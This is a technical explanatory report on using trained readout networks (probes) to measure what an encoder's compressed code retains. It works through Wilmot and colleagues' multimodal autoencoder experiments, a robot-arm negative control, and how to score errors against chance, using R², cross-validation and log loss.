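# Measuring what a learned code retains with trained readout networks

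## What a readout network is and what question it answers

A readout network is a neural network that researchers train to recover a chosen quantity from the internal code of another network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until some measure of error is small. Many networks compress their input into a short list of numbers, the code, before producing an output. This compression loses information, but nobody can tell what information by inspecting the weights, which may number in the billions. To find out, researchers train a readout network to predict one particular quantity from the code, such as the position of a robot's arm, and measure its errors on new examples.

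### The encoder, its code and the original decoder

Photo compression is the everyday case. A phone that saves a picture as an ordinary JPEG file discards detail that the eye will hardly miss, following rules that engineers wrote by hand. Newer systems learn the rules from data. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, review the common design. One network, the encoder, turns the picture into a list of numbers, the latent code. Software rounds the numbers and packs them into a file. A second network, the decoder, turns them back into a picture. Engineers train both networks together to keep down the sum

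rate + λ × distortion,

where the rate is the expected number of bits in the file, the distortion is the difference between the rebuilt picture and the original, and the constant λ sets how much quality counts against size. The technique has left the laboratory: JPEG, the committee behind the familiar format, published an international standard of this kind, JPEG AI, in 2025.

The encoder E computes a code z = E(y) from an input y, and the decoder D returns an approximation ŷ = D(z). An image codec limits the size of z in bits. Research systems often limit the number of components in z instead, called the bottleneck width. Wilmot, Baldassarre and Triesch (2021), in *Learning Abstract Representations through Lossy Compression of Multi-Modal Signals*, use the simplest version, the autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer much narrower than the input.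 A purely linear autoencoder with squared error needs no measurement, because it keeps the same subspace as principal component analysis, which retains the directions in which the data vary most. Wilmot and colleagues point out that for nonlinear networks it is hard to characterise exactly what is lost.

Suppose a shop photographs its cups from a fixed position and keeps only the codes. Each photograph y depends on a few underlying facts, called sources, such as the cup's height, its colour and the position of the lamp. We write x for the source under study, here the height, and want to know whether the codes still contain it. The decoder's pictures give a rough idea at best. The decoder was trained to match the photograph over all pixels at once, and a rim two pixels too low barely worsens the match. Its output is also a picture, so somebody would still have to measure the cup in it.

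### An outside instrument

A readout network takes the code z and returns a height without reconstructing the picture. This report borrows the term from Wilmot and colleagues, who first trained the encoder and decoder, then trained separate readout networks to recover the original sources from the code. They used the remaining error as a proxy for what the encoding had lost.

The encoder has to stay frozen while the readout learns. Training passes the error backward through a network and adjusts every weight that contributed to it. If nothing stops the error at z, it also reaches the encoder and shifts the encoder's weights towards storing height, because this lowers the readout's error. The final score would then describe a code that the experiment had changed.

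In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained networks to rebuild photographs from the numbers in various layers of AlexNet, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. When they kept AlexNet fixed, the reconstructions from its upper layers were blurred. When they used the same architecture but let AlexNet's weights change as well, the error at those layers fell steeply, and photographs could be rebuilt almost perfectly even from the last of the five convolutional layers. They interpreted the difference in error as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet loses because it wasn't trained for reconstruction.

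In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare their readouts, which they call probes, to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe has adjustable parts of its own but must not influence what it measures, so a single "stop gradient" instruction blocks the backward signal. A frozen code also saves time because it can be computed once and stored. With one large image network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 training examples a second by running the model, but about 6,000 a second from stored codes.

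The score has to come from examples the readout was not trained on, because a readout with enough weights can memorise its training examples. If the shop has 500 cups and every cup has its own code, the readout can use each code as an identifier and memorise the 500 heights. It could do this even if someone had shuffled the heights among the cups, but what it learned would not help it predict the height of a new cup. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the same warning about brain recordings, where overfitting can produce high accuracy on the training data even though the recorded responses contain no information about the stimulus.

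How much the test examples must differ from the training examples depends on the claim. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that learns to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should succeed on fresh recordings with the same two photographs almost anywhere in the visual system, even in the retina, because different pictures produce different responses. That success reveals almost nothing about cats and dogs in general, which would require a test with other cats and dogs. Similarly, the shop can test with new photographs of old cups or with photographs of new cups, but only new cups rule out the serial-number trick.

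### Variance, squared error and bits

Four cups can illustrate the quantities the method relies on. Their heights are 7, 9, 11 and 13 centimetres, all equally common, so the mean is 10. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between prediction and truth.

Now suppose the code keeps only whether a cup is short (7 or 9) or tall (11 or 13). The best readout outputs 8 for every short cup and 12 for every tall one. It is always off by one centimetre, so its mean squared error is 1. Always guessing 10, without seeing the code, gives an error of 5, which is the chance level.

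The answer is 8, even though no cup is 8 centimetres tall, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the heights that remain possible given the code. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain the blur in their rebuilt photographs the same way. Their network approximates a weighted average of all the natural images that could have produced the code, so details the code doesn't determine come out blurred.

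*Mutual information* expresses what the code has kept in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking out one of four equally common heights takes two such answers. Somebody who already knows "short" or "tall" needs only one more. The code has therefore cut the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1:

I(x; z) = H(x) − H(x | z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

H(x) is the uncertainty about the height before seeing the code, and H(x | z) is what remains afterwards. The definition doesn't limit how much computation is needed to recover the height from the code.

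### What success on new data shows

The cup has a height, the height shapes the photograph, and the encoder turns the photograph into a code. In symbols this is a chain, x → y → z, in which the encoder works from the photograph and has no other contact with the cup. For any such chain a theorem known as the data-processing inequality holds:

I(x; z) ≤ I(x; y).

Processing can preserve or lose information about x, but it cannot add any. The readout is another processing step, so its prediction x̂ = R(z) satisfies I(x; x̂) ≤ I(x; z), however large the readout is and however long it is trained. Wilmot and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup, whose printed picture can only be seen and whose temperature can only be felt. If a photograph of the cup holds no trace of its temperature, neither does any code computed from the photograph, so no readout can recover the temperature from that code.

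By the theorem, if z kept nothing about height, the readout's answers on new cups would be unrelated to the true heights and could beat the constant answer 10 only by luck. Beating that answer on enough new cups to make luck unlikely is therefore strong evidence that z kept information about height.

This holds only if z is the sole path from x to the prediction. If the readout also receives the file name, and the file name includes a catalogue number that correlates with the height, a correct prediction no longer shows that z retains the height. Extra information can also enter less obviously. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) contrast their own technique, which uses only a network's final code, with DeConvNet, an earlier visualisation method that also needs information about the activity of several intermediate layers. Dosovitskiy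 and Brox add that this extra information concerns the locations of the strongest responses, and that DeConvNet does not work without it. A sharp picture from DeConvNet therefore doesn't prove that the final code held the detail, because some of the detail came from the intermediate layers.

### In the code, within reach, in use

It is easy to confuse three separate questions: whether the code contains the height, whether a given reader can extract it, and whether the system uses it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representations in much the same way.

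Mutual information shows only whether the information is present, and whether it can be extracted depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it. Their biological example is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, since the rest of the brain works it out from them. Yet a simple linear decoder, which only forms weighted sums, cannot extract it. Researchers use the term "usable information" for the part that a specified class of readers can extract.

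A failed readout is therefore more ambiguous than a successful one, because the information may be missing or the readout network may be unable to extract it. For example, when Dosovitskiy and Brox applied Mahendran and Vedaldi's technique to the upper layers of AlexNet, the images were fairly sharp but lost the colours and positions of objects. Their own trained networks recovered the colours and rough positions from the same layers. Someone who had seen only the first set of images might have wrongly concluded that AlexNet discards colour.

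A readout network can recover information that no later part of the system uses, even when the code holds it in a convenient form. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention "leftover" information from earlier processing as one way this happens, and they list "the model uses it" among the conclusions that a probe cannot support. Testing whether the system uses the information requires changing the code and observing what the system does. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also stress that, for the senses, a decoder maps activity back to the stimulus, while the brain maps it onward to behaviour.

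Philosophers disagree about what the word "representation" should cover. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, which require that the activations bear information about a property and that the system use that information for its task. The paper objects that tying the definition to a task makes it much less general. The choice of definition does not affect the measurement, and plain words such as "contains", "can extract" and "uses" avoid the dispute.

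### Origins

The method grew out of several older lines of work, now mainly of historical interest, and the earliest was in neuroscience. At the end of the 1980s, in *Reading a Neural Code*, Bialek, Rieke and colleagues recorded the electrical spikes of a single motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly while the fly watched a pattern jitter from side to side. They fitted a filter that reconstructed the pattern's velocity from the spike times with the least squared error, and showed the result on a stretch of recording they had not used for the fit. They were surprised that a simple linear filter did well. The encoder stayed fixed because the filter was computed after the recording and could not affect the fly.

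Image inversion applied the idea to artificial networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from random noise and adjusted an image until its code matched the given one, with a mild general preference for natural-looking images. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced this search with a trained second network, the form that readout studies use now. This moved the slow computation into training, so a reconstruction took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

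Alain and Bengio addressed a different puzzle. By the data-processing inequality, no layer of an ordinary image classifier can contain more information about the correct label than the layer before it, yet their linear probes became more accurate with depth. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probe's error on validation images was 99% at the raw input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Mutual information cannot describe this improvement, because it does not increase from one layer to the next. They illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of raw file contents in hexadecimal. The printout contains more information, but a person can understand only the photograph quickly enough to escape.

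Probing then spread quickly through language model research, mostly between 2016 and 2019. Barez and colleagues still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent. More recently, some researchers have replaced the probe with a language model fine-tuned to answer written questions about another model's activations.

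## A complete test, from known sources to error curves

Unlike its colour or its temperature, the shape of a coffee cup reaches both the eye and the hand. Wilmot and colleagues wanted to know which of these facts survive when a network squeezes several senses into one short code. They expected shared facts such as the shape to fare best. A code that stores the shape once can use it to rebuild both the picture and the feel of the cup, whereas the colour helps with the picture alone. In bits, with v for the visual signal and h for the signal from the hand,

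H(v, h) = H(v) + H(h) − I(v; h).

Encoding the two signals together therefore takes I(v; h) fewer bits than encoding them separately. A code can keep everything if and only if it has room for H(v, h) bits.

Nobody can check this with real cups, because nobody has a complete list of the facts behind a photograph. So the researchers first invented the facts themselves, then moved on to a simulated robot.

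### Inputs built from known sources

Each artificial example begins with random numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The default setting has two senses and twelve numbers. Four numbers, x_m, influence both senses (m stands for mutual). Another four, x_e,1, influence only the first sense, and the last four, x_e,2, influence only the second (e stands for exclusive). All twelve are independent, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the others.

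Each sense depends on eight sources, its own four and the shared four. But an eye receives light from a cup, never the cup's height as a number. To imitate this, Wilmot and colleagues feed the eight sources x_i of sense i into a network C_i with random weights, which they leave untrained, and standardise the result:

y_i = (C_i(x_i) − μ_i) / σ_i.

The constants μ_i and σ_i give every component of y_i mean 0 and variance 1. Each sense's input has 80 components, ten times its number of sources. The encoder receives the two inputs concatenated, 160 numbers in all, and each number is a mixture of shared and exclusive sources.

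If the random network had already lost a source, the readout would fail and we would wrongly attribute the loss to the encoder. To prevent this, the network spreads the eight sources over 80 outputs, ten times as many, so the encoder's inputs should retain essentially everything. This assumption is easy to check by training a readout on y before training one on z. The error of the readout on y indicates how much of each source was available for the encoder to keep.

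Standardising also matters because the autoencoder's loss sums squared errors, so a sense with larger values would weigh more. Here every component starts with the same variance and both senses have 80 components, so neither can dominate. The robot experiment lacks this balance, which makes its results harder to interpret.

### One autoencoder for every width

The encoder E turns the 160 numbers into a code z with d_z components, and the original decoder D tries to rebuild them. Training minimises

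‖D(E(y)) − y‖² / (n · d_y),

summed over the examples in a batch, where n is the number of senses and d_y the number of components per sense. The sources appear nowhere in this loss. Whatever the code keeps of them, it keeps because it helps to rebuild the inputs. The researchers train a fresh autoencoder for every bottleneck width from 1 up to a maximum.

Next come the readouts. One network, R_m, learns to recover the four shared sources from z, and for each sense i another network, R_e,i, learns to recover that sense's exclusive sources. The errors are

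r_m = average of ‖R_m(z) − x_m‖² / d_m,

r_e = average of ‖R_e,i(z) − x_e,i‖² / d_e,

where d_m and d_e are the numbers of shared and exclusive sources. Dividing by them makes both values errors per source, so that a group of 22 sources and a group of 4 are comparable. Because every source has variance 1, a guesser who ignores the code and always answers 0 scores 1.0.

Every network in the artificial test has three fully connected layers. The first two have 200 units each and use a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero), and the last is linear. Training runs for 2,500 batches of 128 examples, or 320,000 examples in total, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Wilmot and colleagues run each experiment three times and plot the mean, with a band for the standard deviation.

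One width deserves special attention. The default setting has

d_min = d_m + n · d_e = 4 + 2 × 4 = 12

independent sources, so a code with twelve components could give each source a component of its own. In further runs the researchers raise the number of exclusive sources per sense from 4 to 10, 16 and 22, which moves this mark to 24, 36 and 48. They also raise the number of senses from two to five, which moves it to 24.

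### Three ways of producing the code

The procedure so far is the baseline, joint encoding. A control keeps the same inputs but has the decoder reconstruct the original sources x_i instead of the inputs y_i, so the decoder no longer has to reproduce the random mixing.

A third arrangement, cross-modality prediction, is meant to remove the exclusive sources before compression (a "modality" is a sense). For each sense i, a network M_i takes only y_i as input and learns to predict the inputs of all the other senses. The autoencoder then compresses these predictions instead of the inputs, and the readouts use the resulting code as before.

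This should work because a network trained on squared error does best when it outputs the average of the other sense's input, given what it has seen. The exclusive sources of sense i don't influence the other sense, so knowing them doesn't change that average. A perfect predictor's output would therefore depend only on the shared sources. Wilmot and colleagues treat the other sense as normally distributed around the prediction with a fixed spread, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. If a shared source changed only the spread and not the average, this predictor would lose that source too.

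### What the curves showed

Under joint encoding, the readouts recovered the shared sources better than the exclusive ones at every width, which is the study's main finding.

Wilmot and colleagues attribute this to how often each source affects the loss, which is once per sense for a shared source and only once in total for an exclusive one. The arithmetic is easiest in the control, where the decoder rebuilds the sources. With two senses it has to produce 16 numbers, because the four shared sources appear in each sense's list. Without any code, the total squared error is 16 on average. If each component of the code stores one source, a four-component code that holds the shared sources removes 8 from the error, while one that holds four exclusive sources removes only 4. With five senses, the reductions are 20 and 4.

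If this explanation is right, adding senses should strengthen the preference, and it did. Under joint encoding and in the control, the error on the shared sources fell faster with width when there were more senses. Cross-modality prediction gave nearly the same curves for any number of senses. This is also consistent with the explanation, because the prediction stage removes most of the exclusive information, so the autoencoder's task is much the same however many senses there are.

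The counting argument accounts well for the direction of the effect and its growth with the number of senses, but not for its size. Taken literally, it implies that in the control a code of up to four components should hold only shared sources. Yet at small widths the preference for shared sources was weaker in the control than under joint encoding. The readouts did better on exclusive sources and worse on shared ones. The researchers report this difference but don't explain it.

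The shared sources remained easier to recover even in codes wider than d_min, which have room for all the sources. Wilmot and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to imperfect function fitting by the networks. This is plausible, but the curves don't show whether the encoder failed to store a source or the readout failed to extract it. Training a larger readout on the same code would help to separate the two. Wilmot and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the loss in codes narrower than d_min. Neural networks compute continuous functions, so a code with too few dimensions has to lose something. This explains why there is a loss, but not which sources it affects.

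With cross-modality prediction, the error on the exclusive sources stayed high. In the runs with four exclusive sources per sense, it fell slowly as the code widened, so the researchers tested larger widths and found that it levelled off at around 0.8. At that error, the readouts still recovered about a fifth of the variance of sources that should have been gone. The researchers write that exclusive information cannot, by definition, get through the prediction stage, which is true of a perfect predictor. Some probably got through here because a trained predictor makes mistakes that depend on everything in its input, including the exclusive part.

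*Autonomous Learning in Robotics* (Wilmot, 2022), a doctoral thesis that retells the study, interprets it further. It distinguishes a non-saturated regime, in which the code is wide enough to keep almost everything, from a saturated one, in which the code tends to lose information that only one sense carries. It also concludes that cross-modality prediction can "isolate precisely" the shared information, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.8. Both the article and the thesis express the hope that codes of shared facts will generalise better to new situations, because a cup's shape is enough to guide a grasp, whatever its colour. None of the experiments tests this, since they measure what the code contains and don't have a robot use it to grasp anything.

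### Two robot arms

For a more realistic test, Wilmot and colleagues placed two robot arms side by side in a simulator, each with seven joints. They repeatedly chose random target positions for the joints, gave the arms ten steps of 0.2 seconds to reach them, and recorded a picture and the joint sensor readings at every step. This produced two million samples.

The encoder receives a single image of 32 by 64 pixels, which shows both arms, and the joint positions and velocities of the right arm. It never receives the joint data of the left arm, but the researchers keep them as targets for the readout. Since a simulated scene has no tidy list of sources, the readout has to predict the positions and velocities of the joints and the location of each arm's end effector, the tip that would carry a gripper. One network predicts all of these for both arms at once. The targets differ in where the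 encoder could have learned about them:

| Target | In the image? | In the joint data? | Error with joint encoding | Error with cross-modality prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right arm, joint positions | mostly | yes | low | about 0.2 at best |
| Right arm, joint velocities | no | yes | very low | high, with some leakage |
| Left arm, position | yes | no | end effector readable only above width 14 | above 0.7 at every width |
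| Left arm, joint velocities | no | no | 1.0 at every width | 1.0 at every width |

The velocity of the left arm is the negative control, a target that the readout should be unable to recover. A still image shows where an arm is but not how fast it is moving, and the joint sensor data that would have supplied the speed was withheld, so no encoder could have put the velocity into the code. If the readout had beaten chance on it, the test would have had a flaw, such as training examples in the test data, another route to the answer, or a wrong chance level. The error stayed at 1.0 for both arrangements and all widths.

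The left arm's velocity is a strong control because it is the same kind of quantity as the right arm's, in an arm of the same build that moves in the same way, and the same readout network predicts both. Under joint encoding, the network recovered the right arm's velocity very well, so its failure on the left can hardly come from velocities being difficult to predict. A column of random numbers would also have scored 1.0, but it would have been a weaker check because random numbers cannot leak through the physics of the scene.

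The control cannot detect every leak. An arm may tend to move faster in the middle of its range than near the end, in which case an image would contain some information about speed. But without the direction of movement, the best guess for the velocity would still be about zero, and the squared error would still be 1.0. The result does rule out a leak that shifts the average prediction, the kind that would distort the other curves.

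Under cross-modality prediction, the error for the left arm's position stayed above 0.7, and Wilmot and colleagues call this information properly filtered out. But the control shows that a truly absent target gives an error of 1.0, so an error near 0.7 would mean the readout still recovers a noticeable part of the position, up to 30% of the variance. Wilmot and colleagues do report that some of the right arm's velocity leaked through. They suspect the step in which a network predicts the whole image from the joint data, because its output is so much larger than its input that it has plenty of room to carry velocity information.

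Cross-modality prediction also made the right arm's joint positions harder to read out, with an error of about 0.2 at best. The researchers point out that some joints are invisible in the image, such as the last one, which rotates the wrist, and that one part of an arm sometimes hides another. What the camera cannot see is not shared between the senses, so the prediction stage should remove it. Alternatively, the network that predicts joints from images may not have been good enough. Separate errors for each joint would help decide between these explanations. If the first is right, the error should be large for the wrist and small for the joints in plain view.

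Under joint encoding, the left arm's end effector became readable only above width 14. The right arm's joint data consist of seven positions and seven velocities, 14 values in all, and according to Wilmot and colleagues the code fully represents them at that width. In the article, the end effector is recovered "only for latent sizes greater than 14". But in the thesis, Wilmot writes that "only the left end-effector position" is recovered above that width, which would mean that the left arm's joint positions could not be recovered.

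The original decoder's pictures show the same order. As the joint code widened from 1 to 64 components, the decoder at first rebuilt neither half of the image, then the half with the right arm, and finally the whole frame. With cross-modality prediction, it never rebuilt the left half.

The right arm's velocity doesn't fit the apparent pattern that shared information goes in first. It is only in the joint data, yet the code kept it ahead of the left arm's position, which is only in the image. This conflicts with the thesis's rule that the least repeated information disappears first, unless something else favours velocity. Wilmot and colleagues suggest that velocities have low entropy and are easy to compress.

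The loss function is another possible explanation for the order. It averages the squared error separately over the joint data and over the pixels and weights the two averages equally, so that the 2,048 pixels do not dominate the 14 joint readings. But always guessing the mean gives an error of 1 on the standardised joint data and only about 0.027 on the pixels, so reconstructing the joint data perfectly lowers the loss about 37 times as much as reconstructing the image perfectly. This alone should make training favour storing everything about the right arm's joints, shared or not, before anything that only the camera records. Rescaling the pixels to variance 1 and repeating the test would show how much of the order is due to this difference in scale. The artificial data are better evidence for the effect of sharing, because there the researchers standardised every input component.

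Wilmot and colleagues also tried first compressing the images to 100 numbers with a separate autoencoder, then encoding these numbers together with the joint data. The results were similar, though the left arm was filtered out marginally better under cross-modality prediction. They take this as a sign that the principle does not depend on implementation details.

### Choosing targets

The use of independent sources is worth copying because each error can then be interpreted by itself. If the tall cups in a shop were mostly blue, a readout could estimate height from a code that had kept only the colour. It couldn't do this if height and colour were independent.

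Researchers still build their tests this way. *RePercENT* (2026), which separates shared from private information in more than two modalities, draws its test data from independent normal distributions and gives every possible combination of modalities its own group of sources. Two modalities need three groups, as in the study by Wilmot and colleagues. Three modalities need seven, because a source can now belong to two of them but not the third. The groups shrink as modalities are added, so that each modality keeps the same total number of sources. When Wilmot and colleagues added senses, by contrast, the number of sources competing for the code also grew.

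Simulated data have known sources but are less realistic than real recordings. Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *LatentVerse*, present a tool that applies readouts of increasing complexity to a code, and they validate it on simulated data first. In the multimodal simulation, they drew independent factors and made some labels depend on shared factors and others on factors private to one modality. The readouts predicted the labels from the expected parts of the code. The researchers then turned to codes of heart recordings from UK Biobank, a large British health database, where the ground truth is unknown. Even simple readouts could predict the PQ interval, a delay between two phases of the heartbeat, well from codes of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, but codes of heart scans did worse. Alafrange and colleagues can conclude only that the scan codes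 hold the information more weakly or less directly. In a simulation, they would also have known how much of that information was in the data before encoding.

A good set of targets includes some for which the answer is known beforehand. In the robot experiment, some quantities reach the encoder through both senses, some through one and some through neither, so each curve can be predicted before training starts. The absent target, which reaches the encoder through neither sense, is the easiest to add. In an artificial test, it takes one extra line of code to draw four more random numbers that are never fed to any input network. Wilmot and colleagues included an absent target only in the robot experiment. In the artificial one, it would have confirmed that the 0.8 for exclusive sources was a real trace and not a flaw in the measurement.

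### Sweeping the width

Testing an encoder at only one code width can be misleading. With ten code components, the joint encoding of the robot data appears to discard the left arm, while with 20 it retains the left end effector. Both results are correct, but only the full error curve shows that the encoder stores the left arm last rather than ignoring it.

However, widening a code does not always make it retain more factors. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with independent factors in which only one factor, the colour of an object, was selected, and the code started with one component. Widening the code made the colour easier to predict but left the omitted factors about as hard to predict as before. An autoencoder has to rebuild its whole input, so any spare component is useful, but spare components may not help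 with a narrower training goal. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the training objective as well as the code's width, and a flat curve at large widths suggests that the objective is keeping the target out of the code.

The sweep requires training one autoencoder per width, plus the readouts. With two senses, that makes four networks for each width and repeat, so 20 widths and three repeats require 240 training runs. This is feasible with layers of 200 units, but not for a large model. In *FiGuRO*, Schuster, Tonekaboni and Uhler (2026) describe the older practice of training many autoencoders to find a "loss cliff", the width below which the reconstruction error jumps, and say it takes a lot of computation.

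Their alternative finds suitable widths in a single run. It starts with a wide autoencoder whose code has a shared part and a private part for each modality. After training this network normally, they record how well it reconstructs each modality and set a limit on how much worse the reconstruction may get. The algorithm then removes the least important dimensions at regular intervals while the quality stays within the limit, and restores some if the quality stays too low for too long. It narrows the shared part only when all modalities are within the limit. Schuster and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known numbers of sources, including cases with 20 shared dimensions and only 2 private ones per modality, and found that it detected such differences.

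The method estimates how many dimensions the inputs need at a chosen quality but, unlike the sweep, does not show the width at which each target is lost. For a model that takes too much compute to retrain dozens of times, a reasonable compromise is to estimate the critical width this way and then train full models at a few widths on either side of it, with readouts for every target.

### Repeating the runs

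Each point on the curves depends on the random weights of the input networks and the random starting weights of the autoencoder and the readouts. If only the readout is retrained, the spread of the results reflects only chance variation in training the readout. To support a claim about encoders in general, each repeat needs a new autoencoder and, in an artificial test, new input networks as well. Three repeats, as in this study, give only a rough estimate of the spread. They are enough to support a gap that appears at every width and grows with the number of senses, but too few to interpret a small bump at a single width.

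## Scoring the error against chance

A raw error means little without knowing the error from guessing without the code. An error of 0.8 on the exclusive sources meant "mostly lost" only because guessing would have scored 1. On the cups, an error of 0.8 square centimetres would be a good result, since guessing scores 5.

### What a guesser without the code achieves

Take a guesser who never sees the code and gives the same answer c for every cup. If the heights x have mean μ, the expected squared error is

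E[(x − c)²] = Var(x) + (μ − c)².

The guesser can do nothing about the first term. The second vanishes when c = μ. The best blind answer is therefore the mean, and its error, the chance level, is the variance. Dividing by it gives the normalised error and its complement:

r = mean squared error / Var(x),  R² = 1 − r.

The code that kept only "short" or "tall" left an error of 1 against a variance of 5, so r = 0.2 and R² = 0.8. In millimetres the two numbers would be 100 and 500, and r would still be 0.2. Because r does not depend on the unit, its value for a height can be compared with its value for a velocity or a colour value.

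Wilmot and colleagues write that "a random guess would score" 1 on their sources, which have variance 1. The number is right, but the wording describes a different guesser. Somebody who answers with a random draw from the same distribution, independent of the true value, scores 2, because a guess g that varies adds its own variance to the error:

E[(x − g)²] = Var(x) + Var(g) + (μ − E[g])².

For the cups, guessing the height of another cup picked at random gives an average squared error of 10, twice the variance. If the values are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, guessing this way gives an error of 2. A researcher who treats 2 as the chance level might consider an error of 1.5 a modest success, even though the readout does worse than always answering 0, which gives an error of 1.

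### Scores worse than chance

On new data, r often rises above 1 when the code holds little information about height and the training set is small. The readout has learned relations between code and height that held only by chance in the training cups. Its predictions for new cups therefore vary in ways unrelated to the true heights, and this variation adds to the error just as the random draw did. If the predictions vary around the correct mean with variance 1.5, the error is 6.5 and r is 1.3.

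Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R^2*, treat the score as a contest between two predictors that learn from the same n examples, one with access to the inputs and one that only computes the mean. Their R² runs from minus infinity to 1. The simpler predictor also pays something for learning from a sample, since the mean of n examples is not quite the true mean. Its expected error on a new example is

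Var(x) + Var(x)/n = (n + 1)/n × Var(x).

The chance error is 10% above the variance with ten training cups and 0.2% above it with 500. The correction is negligible for most readout studies, but it may not be for a small medical or biological data set.

Hawinkel and colleagues give three possible reasons for a negative R²: the inputs hold too little information about the target, there are too few examples to fit the model, or the model doesn't suit the task. None of these implies that the code holds "negative information". In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) require every class of readouts to include some that ignore the code, so the best readout in the class can never do worse than chance. An r of 1.3 therefore reflects how one readout was trained. It is still worth reporting unchanged, because cutting it off at 1 would hide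 evidence that the readout overfits, and the same overfitting probably reduces accuracy on the other targets too.

A shift between training and test data can also push r above 1, even with a good readout. Suppose the test cups come from a new supplier and average 14 centimetres instead of 10, with the same variance of 5. Always answering 10, the training mean, now gives an error of 5 + 16 = 21. Dividing by the variance of the test cups would give this constant answer an r of 4.2, and a readout that had recovered most of the difference could still score above 1. It is fairer to divide the readout's error by the training mean's error on the test cups, because both predictors then rely on the training cups and are scored on the same test cups.

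With little data, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the examples into several parts, or folds, and test on each fold a model trained on the rest. To get a single R², they can either add up the squared errors over all folds and divide once, or compute an R² in each fold and average. In simulations, Hawinkel and colleagues found that adding up first gave an unbiased score. Averaging over folds, with each fold's own variance in the denominator, gave a very unstable score that was much too low in small samples. This happens because the variance within a small fold can be nearly zero, as when 20 cups are split into ten folds and the two cups in a fold are almost the same height.

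### Errors on other scales

For the camera images in the robot study, the chance level is about 0.027. Suppose the original decoder reached an error of 0.009 (an invented value, for illustration). Then

r = 0.009 / 0.027 = 0.33,

and the decoder has recovered two thirds of the variance in the pixels. Next to the best error of about 0.2 for the right arm's joint positions under cross-modality prediction, 0.009 looks tiny. Relative to chance, it is the worse result.

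Dividing by the chance level assumes that a perfect score is an error of 0. Where it isn't, a more general form helps:

score = (chance − error) / (chance − best attainable).

When the best attainable error is 0, this score equals R². When the target itself contains independent noise, the best attainable error is the variance of that noise. Suppose the shop measured its cups with a worn ruler whose mistakes have variance 0.5 and are independent of everything else. The recorded heights then have variance 5.5, and the best readout of the short-or-tall code has an error of 1.5. Plain R² gives 0.73, because it counts the ruler's mistakes as information missing from the code. The general form gives (5.5 − 1.5) / (5.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, the same as with a perfect ruler. The shop can find the variance of the ruler's mistakes by measuring every cup twice and taking half the average squared difference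 between the two readings.

A measured ceiling is appropriate for measuring what the encoder lost, rather than how well anyone can recover the height. If a readout trained directly on the photographs has an error of 0.5, because handles and shadows hide some rims, the code's score relative to the photographs is (5 − 1) / (5 − 0.5) = 0.89. This ceiling depends on how well that readout performs. Height may be easier to extract from a code than from raw pixels, as linear probes of image classifiers showed for object labels, and then the score can exceed 1.

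Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured a ceiling to address a different question, how good an encoder is for its width. In nine image-recognition networks, they trained readouts that use a layer's output to reconstruct the small patches of data it receives as input. To set the ceiling, they trained a new encoder of the same shape together with its decoder, with reconstruction as the only goal. The new encoder scored higher than the original layer in almost every case, and the gap shows how much better a layer of that width could support reconstruction. The exceptions matter because training may stop short of the best encoder, so the new encoder's score is not a strict upper limit.

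Correcting for the best attainable error does not work for some targets. The velocity of the left robot arm was in neither input, so the best attainable error equals the chance level and the general form becomes zero divided by zero. If the two are close, small fluctuations in the error cause large changes in the score. Plain r is safer in such cases.

### Categories

When the target is a category, such as the colour of a cup, there is no mean to guess. Suppose 70% of the cups are white, 20% blue and 10% red. A guesser who can't see the code does best by always answering "white", which is right 70% of the time. This majority-class accuracy is the chance level. A readout with 76% accuracy has closed only (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 20% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy. Random guessing is too low a baseline here as well. Picking one of the three colours with equal probability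 is right a third of the time, and drawing colours in their true proportions is right 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), so comparing against either makes the readout look better than it is.

Accuracy also ignores everything except the top answer. Most classifiers put out a probability for each category, and their usual training loss, the log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct one. The best blind guesser then states the true proportions every time, and the expected loss is the entropy of the labels:

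H = 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 1.16 bits.

Now imagine a code that divides the cups into two equal halves. In one half 90% are white and 5% each blue and red, in the other 50% are white, 35% blue and 15% red. White is still the best single answer in both halves, so accuracy stays at exactly 70% and the code seems useless. The log loss falls from 1.16 to 1.00 bits. A readout study that reported only accuracy would miss what this code holds about colour. (Many programs compute the loss with natural logarithms. One has to convert the entropy to the same unit before comparing: 1.16 bits are 0.80 nats.)

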